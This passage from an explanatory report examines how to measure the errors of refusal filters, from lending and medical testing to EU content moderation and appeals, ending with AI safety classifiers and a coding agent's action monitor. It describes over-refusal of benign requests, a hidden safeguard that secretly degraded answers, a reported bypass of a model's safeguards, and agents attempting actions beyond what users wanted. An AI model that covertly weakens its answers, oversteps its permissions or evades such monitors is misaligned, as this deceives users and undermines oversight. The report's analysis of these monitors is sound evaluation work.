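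The choice of outcome can determine whether such a model works at all. In the ECG study described earlier, which Obermeyer co-wrote, three models trained on tested patients ranked untested patients less accurately than chance. Schubert and colleagues then trained separate models for different forms of heart disease, using data from a Chinese hospital where every patient had undergone the invasive test. They applied these models to more than 42,000 untested American patients and checked who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days.

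| What the model learned to predict | Score among untested patients (guessing = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Three types of heart attack, in separate models | 0.680 to 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |
| Any of the conditions combined | 0.517 |

Unstable angina, a shortage of blood to the heart without detectable muscle damage, can occur with a normal ECG. Among the patients the angina model rated safest, 34.3% had events, compared with 5.7% of those it rated riskiest. The combined model learned useful signals from the heart attacks and misleading ones from the angina, and the two roughly cancelled out.

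In the researchers' simulations, the ranking reversed only when doctors selected patients partly on information that the model lacked and many of the cases were undetectable from the ECG. With the most selective testing, the reversal began when undetectable cases made up about 35% to 40% of the total.

Similarly, if loan officers approve applicants with weak paperwork only after an impressive interview, those borrowers may repay unusually well. A model given only the paperwork might then treat weak paperwork as a good sign and recommend lending to people who would have failed the interview.

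### Guessing the outcomes of refused loans

Lenders have long used a method called reject inference to fill in missing repayment records. They assign an estimated outcome to each refused applicant, then train or test their credit model on all applicants. The estimates can come from several rules, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

The lender discussed earlier approved 70% of applicants with a particular profile, and 4% of those approved defaulted. Of 1,000 such applicants, it approved 700, of whom 28 defaulted, and refused 300.

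| Assumption about the 300 refused applicants | Estimated defaults among them | Default rate for all 1,000 | Share of refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They default as often as borrowers | 12 | 4.0% | 96% |
| They default twice as often | 24 | 5.2% | 92% |
| They default five times as often | 60 | 8.8% | 80% |
| They all default | 300 | 32.8% | 0% |

The lender's data are identical in every row. Its estimated false discovery rate falls from 96% to zero because of the assumption alone.

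A common version of reject inference trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict outcomes for the refused ones, and then retrains it on both groups. For a logistic regression, the standard type of credit model, this can leave the model exactly as it was. The training procedure chooses coefficients so that, across the accepted applicants,

sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ) × xᵢ = 0

Here yᵢ is applicant i's outcome, pᵢ is the model's predicted chance of default, and xᵢ is the information on the application. If the lender uses pᵢ as the outcome for a refused applicant, that applicant adds (pᵢ − pᵢ) × xᵢ, which is zero. The old coefficients still solve the equation, so adding the refused applicants doesn't change the model.

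Rounding the predictions to "repay" or "default", or increasing the predicted risk of refused applicants, changes the model. The change can be an improvement if the added assumption is close to the truth, but checking this takes new data, such as Monedo's random sample of borrowers. A lender can also look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those loans may have had different terms, and people whom every lender refused will have no such records.

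The assumption that accepted and refused cases behave alike is least convincing when the decision was based on a prediction of the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies cardiac arrest patients, for whom treatment decisions determine whether anyone can observe a recovery. Those decisions may depend on the same prognosis the model is supposed to produce, and on bedside observations missing from the records, so correcting for recorded differences between patients may not be enough.

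### Looking for a fairer alternative

A regulator may want to know whether a lender or employer could have used a different model that was just as accurate but treated groups more equally. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) note that models with similar overall accuracy can make very different predictions about individuals. They developed a way to estimate how much group disparities vary among equally good models when some outcomes are missing.

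Liu and colleagues, in work first posted in June 2026, consider every algorithm that could use the available information. They describe each one by its error rate in each of two groups and by a measure of how differently it treats the groups. An algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other algorithm improves one of these three numbers without making another worse. The table gives an invented comparison.

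| | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 2 | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 12% | 15 points |
| Alternative X | 10% | 11% | 9 points |
| Alternative Y | 8% | 14% | 5 points |

The current model is not on the frontier, because alternative X is at least as good on every measure. Alternative Y alone would not show this, because it makes more errors in group 2. An auditor can calculate the acceptance gap from the inputs and decisions alone, but needs outcomes for the refused cases to calculate the error rates.

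Liu and colleagues can sometimes prove that a better algorithm exists without knowing the outcomes of refused cases. To estimate the whole frontier exactly, they make the same missing-at-random assumption as the medical correction for biopsies, and weight each accepted case by the inverse of its estimated chance of acceptance. This requires a log of refusals, because nobody can estimate that chance from acceptances alone.

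The paper also provides confidence intervals and a test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Both account for sampling error but not for a false assumption. The October 2026 draft describes software and applications to real data as still in development.

### One filter with one threshold

A fully automated filter usually has no more lenient filter to compare it with. If it refuses every case that scores 0.8 or more, two identical cases always receive the same decision. When staff can override the filter, the company may be able to compare strict and lenient staff members, as with judges. Otherwise, the company has to look for changes in the filter itself.

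The example filter refused 600 of 10,000 cases, and 200 of those refused scored between 0.8 and 0.9. The company later raised the threshold to 0.9. Among the next 10,000 cases, 200 fell in the same band. The filter accepted them, and 110 turned out to be good. This suggests that about 110 of the earlier 200 refusals in that band were wrong.

The other 400 earlier refusals scored above 0.9, and the new threshold still blocks such cases. The original false discovery rate was therefore between 18% (110 / 600), if all 400 were correct, and 85% (510 / 600), if all were wrong. The change gives a good estimate for cases near the old threshold but almost no information about the rest. A company that lowers its threshold can make the same comparison in reverse, using outcomes from before the change.

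The estimate assumes that cases with the same score were equally likely to be good in both periods. This may be false if the company changed the threshold because its customers had changed, or if fraudsters responded to the new rule. Cases scoring below 0.8 provide a partial check, because the filter accepted them in both periods. If the share of these cases that were bad doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the company should be reluctant to apply the new outcomes to the old refusals.

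A new version of the model can help in the same way. Suppose the old and new versions would each refuse 600 of the same 10,000 cases, with 450 refused by both. While the new version is running, the company sees outcomes for the 150 cases that only the old version would have refused. If 90 of them are good, at least 15% of the old version's refusals were wrong. The company can similarly check the refusals that only the new version would make by running it on cases from the earlier period. Neither check tests the 450 shared refusals, so comparing versions that mostly agree reveals little about the mistakes of either.

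The company could also run a strict and a lenient version at the same time and assign cases to them at random. The two versions would then be like judges A and B, and the company could use contraction without worrying that conditions had changed between periods.

If neither the threshold nor the model has changed, the company can still look at accepted cases just below the cutoff. For example, 10 of the 40 accepted cases scoring between 0.70 and 0.75 might be bad, and 14 of the 40 scoring between 0.75 and 0.80. The bad rate rises from 25% to 35%, so a reasonable guess for the next band, where the refusals begin, is about 45%. The guess is rough because the 95% interval for the 35% figure alone runs from 22% to 50%. The further a refused case is from the cutoff, the more the estimate depends on the shape of the curve the analyst chose.

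Comparing people on either side of a cutoff is more informative when the outcome is visible for everyone. Applicants who score 0.79 and 0.81 may be almost identical, even though only the first gets a loan. If the refused applicants just above the cutoff are much more likely to lose their homes in the following year, the refusals are a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It can show that refusals harmed applicants near the cutoff, but not whether they would have repaid.

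The comparison fails if people can adjust their scores to get past the filter. An applicant might learn the minimum income and overstate their own just enough to meet it. An unusual number of cases just below the cutoff or repeated attempts by the same applicant would be warning signs.

For any of these comparisons, the company needs the score, threshold and model version for every case, including the accepted ones. The version matters because a score of 0.85 might correspond to a 45% chance that a case is bad under one version and a 60% chance under the next. The company would then have to run both periods' cases through the same version, which it can do only if it has kept the original inputs.

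## Appeals and public registers of refusals

Most companies keep their refusal records private, but some are public in the EU. The 25 statements of reasons that Brandes graded came from the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, a public database of online platforms' decisions to restrict content or accounts. It opened in September 2023 under the Digital Services Act. An undated counter on the site shows 3.8 billion statements from the previous six months and 367 active platforms. Platforms labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

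### What the database leaves out

A statement gives the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground for it, a category such as scams or violence, and the dates when the user posted the content and the platform acted. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema* page, platforms must also describe the facts they relied on. Other fields record whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision.

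The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database does not contain the post, image or video itself. Platforms must also remove personal data before submitting a statement. The Commission's example record has no filter score or appeal result. The database does not include posts that a platform left alone.

An outsider can therefore count how many posts a platform removed as hate speech in a given week but can't read the posts to judge whether they were hate speech. Researchers can't calculate a false discovery rate from the database, however many statements it holds. They can apply for access to the underlying content under Article 40 of the Act, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) notes that this route has not proved reliable.

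Without the content, the category is the main clue to what a platform removed, and it is often a poor one. The most common category is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus note that this catch-all has subcategories for nudity and adult sexual material, which overlap with more specific categories. Breaking a specific rule also breaches the platform's terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either label. A rise in one category may therefore mean only that a platform has changed its labelling.

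In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) examined 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections. TikTok reported a surge of account suspensions on 10 May 2024, but its explanations were too generic to show whether the surge was related to the elections. LinkedIn's statements from 11 September were more useful because they labelled a batch of comments as harmful to civic discourse or elections and included dates showing that users had posted them in mid-July. A later version of the study, *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), concluded that problems found in the database's first months persisted a year after its launch.

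### Two records from the same platform

Platforms must also publish periodic reports with totals for their moderation decisions. Large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template. Its categories match those in the database, so researchers can compare the two records at scale, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

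*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) made this comparison for eight platforms, using 630 million statements. The table gives results for seven of them. It covers decisions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own terms, so the two columns should match.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
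|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The records were also inconsistent about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled no statement in the database as fully automated. Earlier studies had found the same mismatch, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025), so the new template did not fix it. X labelled nearly all its statements as involving no automation, although it said it had acted on almost all the content the day it appeared. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci consider this implausible.

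These differences don't prove that anyone meant to mislead. The researchers suggest that separate teams or systems may produce the two records, and that platforms interpret "partially automated" and "fully automated" differently. But the mismatches limit how analysts can use the data. Someone counting the Facebook removals made by software alone would get zero from the database and a very different answer from the report.

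Both records could be incomplete even if they agreed, because the platform writes both. Tessa, Amram and colleagues therefore also propose using Article 40 to obtain the moderated content and its metadata, reconstructing the statements a platform should have submitted, and comparing them with those in the database. This would be a stronger check, but it would still depend on the platform handing over complete data.

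### Why the appeal success rate is not an error rate

When a user appeals, a person or an automated system judges the refused case again. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reported that users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the Act took effect. Platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

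This does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong, because the denominator includes only decisions that someone contested.

The example filter wrongly refused 150 cases and correctly refused 450, so its false discovery rate is 25%. The table shows three ways people might respond, assuming every appeal is decided correctly.

| Appeals from the 150 wrongly refused | Appeals from the 450 rightly refused | Share of appeals that succeed | Successful appeals as a share of all 600 refusals |
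|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 10% |
| 30 | 90 | 25% | 5% |
| 15 | 135 | 10% | 2.5% |

The success rate ranges from 10% to 60%, although the filter made the same mistakes each time. It matches the false discovery rate only in the second row, where both groups appeal at the same rate. In practice, people who know they broke a rule may not appeal, which would raise the success rate. People who were wrongly refused may not know they can appeal or may doubt it will help, which would lower it.

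Some of the 50 million reversals in the Commission's total may have corrected false negatives, because the EU's complaint procedures cover people who reported a post that the platform then left up, as well as people whose own posts it removed.

### Medicare Advantage appeals

Health insurance provides an unusual chance to compare appeals with a random sample of denials. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million prior authorisation requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. In the inspector general's random sample of denials from 2019, only 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

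If 80.7% of all denials in 2024 had been wrong, insurers would have wrongly refused about 3.3 million requests, six times as many as the random sample's rate implies. Appeals probably succeed so often because doctors appeal the denials they expect to overturn.

A better use of the appeal figures is to divide the successful appeals by all the denials:

11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%

Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total. KFF found that people appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019, the year of the random sample. If about four in five of those appeals succeeded, insurers reversed about 6% of that year's denials, less than half the share that the inspector general's reviewers found to meet the rules.

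Even so, some reversals may not mean that the original denial was a mistake. For example, a doctor may send a test result that the insurer had not seen, in which case both the denial and the later approval might have been right.

### Appeals to an outside body

People in the EU can also take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights, but platforms don't have to follow its rulings.

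Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* reports 10,285 decisions. The centre examined the disputed content in 2,907 of them, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 and upholding it in 1,193. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default.

The overturn rate is 59% among the cases examined. Including defaults would raise it to 88%, but a default is not evidence of whether the platform's decision was right. The 59% also combines disputes about very different decisions.

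| What the platform did | Cases the centre examined | Share overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Left reported content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

About three quarters of the cases the centre examined concerned content a platform had left up, so its overall rate mostly reflects possible false negatives. The 52% rate for removed content is the most useful figure for wrong refusals. One of the removal cases came from a Czech photographer whose nude portrait Meta had removed from Facebook. The centre overturned the removal because the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required, and Meta restored the photo.

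Neither the 52% nor the 63% measures how often platforms make mistakes. Many of the disputes about content left up came from campaign groups that had looked for examples of hate speech. Three of these groups submitted more than 1,000 of the cases the centre examined, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. Platforms also influenced the results by supplying content in only some cases. If a platform were more likely to send material when it expected to win, the overturn rate among examined cases would be too low.

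The European Commission reported that the outside bodies together overturned the decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. It did not specify in its announcement how many of those were defaults.

### What successful appeals can prove

Agarwal and colleagues argue that appeals can still be useful if nobody treats them as an estimate. In the earlier table, successful appeals made up between 2.5% and 10% of all refusals, all below the true false discovery rate of 25%. If every successful appeal identifies a different wrong refusal, there must be at least as many wrong refusals as successful appeals.

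All three authors work at Meta. Their paper is theoretical and uses no platform data, so it does not show how often the method would detect a problem in practice.

Write D for the number of posts a platform removed, R for the number it restored after appeals and F for the unknown number it removed wrongly. Then

R ≤ F

This holds no matter who appeals. If only experienced users appeal, or only people in one country, R may be far below F, but it cannot exceed F. But to estimate F from R, an analyst would have to know how people who appeal differ from those who don't.

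Some restored posts may have broken the rules after all. If ε is the share of restorations that did not correct a genuine mistake, then

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

Suppose a platform has promised that no more than b of its removals will be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues call b the error budget. The platform has missed its target if

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

In one example, a platform removes a million posts and restores 47,000 after appeals. Its error budget of 3% allows 30,000 wrong removals. If every restoration corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of removals were wrong, which is more than the budget allows.

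The platform could object that its appeal reviewers were too generous. For the target to survive, at least 17,000 of the 47,000 restorations would have to be unjustified:

1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value. A reader can then judge whether a platform could plausibly have been wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted, without knowing the exact value of ε.

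The check also works before all the appeals have arrived, because later ones can only increase R. In this example, the platform would exceed its budget after about 64% of the eventual restorations. If it were heading for 150,000 restorations, it would exceed it after only 20%. The check involves no sampling, so an auditor can repeat it every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm from sampling error.

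### Assumptions behind the lower bound

The argument does not require people who appeal to be typical, but it does make other assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Every counted restoration belongs to a removal in the group being checked | The platform compares March's restorations with March's removals, although some of the posts came down in February |
| Each wrong removal counts once | A user appeals twice, and the log records two restorations |
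| The second review uses the same evidence, policy and standard | The user supplies new context, or reviewers restore posts whenever they are in doubt |
| A restoration means that the removal broke the platform's own policy | A reviewer mistakenly restores a post that the policy bans |
| The target applies to this group of removals, and the platform set it before seeing the results | The published figure is a long-term average or an aspiration |

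The first assumption is easy to break. Suppose a platform removes two million posts in February and one million in March. In March, it restores 40,000 of the posts it removed in February. That is 2% of February's removals, which is within a 3% budget, but dividing 40,000 by March's removals gives 4%, which appears to exceed it. To calculate the rate correctly, the platform needs to link each restoration to the original decision.

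A platform may also restore posts without an appeal, such as when it withdraws a faulty model and reverses all of that model's removals. When the check appears to find a problem, Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely explanation, so an auditor should look for them first. If the platform can't match its restorations to its removals, that is itself a serious fault in its records.

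Appeal reviewers who share the filter's misreading of a policy will reject valid appeals, which makes R too low. The outside bodies' decisions suggest that internal review leaves some wrong removals in place. These cases loosen the bound but don't invalidate it.

### A limit on recall

User reports provide a similar bound on false negatives. Suppose a platform leaves up a post, someone reports it, and a reviewer decides that it broke the rules all along. The filter missed at least one bad post. If C is the number of confirmed misses and T is the number of correct removals, then

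recall ≤ T / (T + C)

In Agarwal and colleagues' example, the platform removes a million posts and later confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, so the platform could not have met a target of 95%. If the 47,000 restored posts were wrongly removed, the number of correct removals, T, is at most 953,000 and the limit falls to 87.2%. As with appeals, an auditor can reduce C, the number of confirmed misses, to account for posts that reviewers wrongly removed after a report.

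This limit is easier to get wrong than the one on wrongful removals, because T has to include bad posts removed by every system the platform uses. If a second system had correctly removed another two million posts of the same kind, the true limit would be 3,000,000 / 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the 95% target would be possible after all.

### Why staying within the budget proves nothing

If the platform restored only 10,000 of the million posts, that would be 1% of removals, well within the 3% budget. The true error rate could still be 2%, 10% or 50%, because the count leaves out wrong removals that nobody successfully appealed. A platform could also lower the figure without correcting any mistakes, by making appeals harder or rejecting more of them.

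In some cases the check could not have found a problem. If users were allowed to appeal only 25,000 of the million removals, successful appeals could not exceed 2.5% of removals, even if every appeal succeeded. Agarwal and colleagues want auditors to report such results as "uninformative", separately from cases where the check could have found a breach but did not.

A random audit can examine removals that nobody appealed, but combining it with appeals is harder than it looks. Raising an alarm when R is higher than the audit's upper limit for the number of wrong removals doesn't test the quality of moderation, as Agarwal and colleagues realised after building this check.

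Suppose the true error rate rises from 2% to 10%. An accurate audit might give a range of 1.5% to 2.5% before the change and 9% to 11% after it. If half of the wrong removals lead to successful appeals, R rises from 1% to 5% of removals but stays below the audit's upper limit both times. The alarm doesn't go off, even though the error rate is five times higher. It can go off only if the audit's range didn't contain the true rate or one of the assumptions failed, so it is useful for finding faults in the measurements. To test quality, the auditor has to compare the results with a fixed target.

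### What EU rules require

The EU does not require platforms to set such a target. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* requires them to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation and describe how they calculated these figures. The very largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. Platforms may add other measures, including the false discovery and false omission rates.

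Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that platforms reported for the second half of 2025, including these five.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, can be high even when a filter misses most bad posts, because bad posts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 posts are bad, a filter that accepts everything is 99% accurate but has a recall of zero. For this reason, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argued that "accuracy" in the Act's reporting requirement should mean precision and recall, and the Commission now asks for both in its template.

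YouTube's recall would mean that its software caught fewer than two in every 1,000 violations. YouTube reported recall of almost 100% for advertisements, so a different calculation method may explain some of the gap. The EU rules let platforms choose their own methods, which makes comparisons risky even within one company. Meta, for example, reported higher precision for both Facebook and Instagram under those rules than in its quarterly report for the third quarter of 2025. The two sets of figures may cover different countries and types of decision.

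Another weakness, according to Agarwal and colleagues, is that a platform may be able to base its accuracy figure on appeals. In their example, 47,000 of a million removals were reversed, so the platform could report that 95.3% of its removals were accurate. Appeals could never contradict that figure because it is calculated from them, and the platform could raise it by rejecting more appeals.

Even a figure based on a random sample describes only past performance. A platform that reports precision of 96% has not committed to any level, so there is no target to check the appeal records against. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms set precision and recall targets for a defined group of decisions, without reference to complaints, and publish them in advance. Afterwards, the platforms would publish the number of removals, how many affected users could appeal, how many removals they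 reversed and how many misses they confirmed.

A platform could respond by choosing a target so easy that it would never miss it. To discourage this, Agarwal and colleagues would require platforms to publish the same targets they use internally and explain any changes. An outside auditor would need access to a platform's internal documents to check that the targets match.

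## Filters on AI models and coding agents

AI companies have also published error rates for the filters on their models and agents. One such filter missed between 6% and 81% of dangerous actions, depending on the test. The tests differed in which cases they used and in who decided what was dangerous.

### Refusal rates for prompts and answers

Some AI companies run classifiers alongside their main model. These are usually smaller AI systems that read the user's prompt and the model's answer, and block the exchange if it looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built to target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden content, have an AI model generate examples of each, and train the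 classifiers on those examples.

An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, far too much for normal use. The researchers then built a version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Adding the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a later system in shadow mode on live traffic to one Claude model during December 2025. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

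The first figure counts conversations and the second counts queries, so the nearly eightfold drop doesn't directly measure improvement. If each query had a 0.05% chance of refusal, a conversation with eight queries would have about a 0.4% chance of containing at least one refusal. The two systems also covered different weapons. Cunningham and colleagues list a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic for their implementation of the older design, so the new design may account for only a small part of the drop.

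Both figures are refusal rates, not false positive rates. A refusal rate is the number of refusals, correct or mistaken, divided by the number of all queries, good or bad. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million queries, and any number of those could be mistakes.

| Harmful queries among the 500 refused | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 80% |
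| 450 | 0.005% | 10% |

When nearly all queries are good, the refusal rate works as an upper limit on the false positive rate, but estimating the false discovery rate requires re-judging a sample of the refusals. Shadow running makes this re-judging easier because the model finishes its answer and a reviewer can read the whole exchange.

The refusal rate across all traffic can also be low even when the rate on one subject is high. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If 1% of queries were about chemistry and all the refusals were among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean the filter refused one chemistry question in 20.

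### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that the company expected to refuse many good requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it deliberately blocked some requests that it knew were probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more benign ones. In biology the company went further and blocked almost all queries, as it acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

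Users still got an answer after a refusal. The system showed a notice and passed the request to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a report that researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, then restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. It warned that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but did not publish a figure for the increase.

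In August, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

Fallbacks can drop by 85% without mistakes dropping by 85%. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, 50 of them harmful, and the new one flags 150 of the same requests.

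| | Old classifier | New classifier, if it still catches all 50 | New classifier, if it catches only 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Good requests flagged | 950 | 100 | 120 |
| Harmful requests newly missed | | 0 | 20 |
| False discovery rate | 95% | 67% | 80% |

The number of fallbacks falls by 85% either way. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no recall figure.

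The size of the remaining problem depends on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a refusal of a request outside the topics it means to block. By that definition, refusing a toxicology question from a scientist developing a medicine is correct. The same refusal would be a false positive if the term covered every refusal of a request where nobody intends or causes harm.

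### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against helping people build cutting-edge AI models, but this one operated without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the system deliberately limited the quality of its answer when it detected such a request. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document published with the model, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

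Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's explanation. Flagged requests would now go to the weaker model with a notice every time, and developers who reach the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be more robust and takes longer to build. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and launch it quickly "with very few false positives".

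Nobody outside the company could have checked that last claim. A user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguard had weakened it or the model was bad at the task. Users couldn't appeal a refusal they didn't know about, so a count of successful appeals would have stayed at zero however many mistakes the filter made. An outside researcher could have sent a thousand harmless requests but could not have counted how many the filter caught. Anyone comparing AI models on this kind of work would have measured a mixture of the model's ability and the filter's interference, without knowing the proportions. Anthropic could have logged the flagged requests and re-judged a sample, but outsiders would have had to trust its report of the result.

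The 0.03% estimate does not help much either, because it is also a refusal rate averaged over all traffic, and most users never ask about training large AI models. The rate among people who do could have been many times higher.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on the 89 computing tasks in Terminal-Bench, a public test. The weaker fallback model answered 29.9% of the requests sent to Fable 5, and the paper warns that Fable 5's scores describe the filtered service and not the model alone. The 29.9% includes any requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it is not a false positive rate. The researchers could calculate it only because the refusals were visible.

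### Screening an agent's actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It originally asked the user for permission before it ran commands or changed files, but people stop reading prompts that they see all day. Users accepted 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode replaces the prompts with an automated filter, which works as follows:

1. The software approves some routine kinds of action automatically.
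2. For everything else, a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks at it again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.
4. If it refuses, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

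The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved.

In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check reduced false positives to 0.4% but raised false negatives to 17%.

Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode independently in April 2026, in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August, and published further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October it announced the same change for most of its apps. The table compares the main results.

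| Cases | How the testers knew which were dangerous | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Not stated | 0.4% | |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later | | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic generated them to be dangerous | | 5.7% |
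| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study of human reviewers | Anthropic chose them to be dangerous | | 11% |
| 253 actions by an agent given deliberately ambiguous tasks | A written rule listed what the agent could touch | 19.8% | 81.0% |

### What Anthropic's own tests measured

With 10,000 actions, sampling error is small, and the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 0.5%. The labels are less certain because Anthropic does not explain how it decided which actions were harmless. If it treated every refusal as a mistake, a few of the roughly 40 it counted may have been correct.

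The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic notes that the sample is small because it grows only when Claude attempts something dangerous in a real session and someone records it.

Each of those 52 actions is in the sample because an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards. As with appeals, the sample therefore depends on who happened to object, and it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If actions that people overlook are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true false negative rate is above 17%. It could also be lower, since employees may have refused some actions that were only slightly out of line.

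For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. It would not have run the command even if the tester had approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

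| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding a person as a second check would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

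This is good evidence that the classifier detects obvious danger more often than a distracted person does. It is weaker evidence about people protecting their own work, because the testers' own files were not at risk. If many testers saw the same few commands, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases. The test also included only planted bad cases, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%.

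The classifier missed 11% of these commands and 17% of the 52 real actions. These results don't conflict, because the interval for the 17% figure includes 11%, and clearly dangerous commands are likely to be easier to spot than well-meant actions that go slightly too far. In most of the missed real actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

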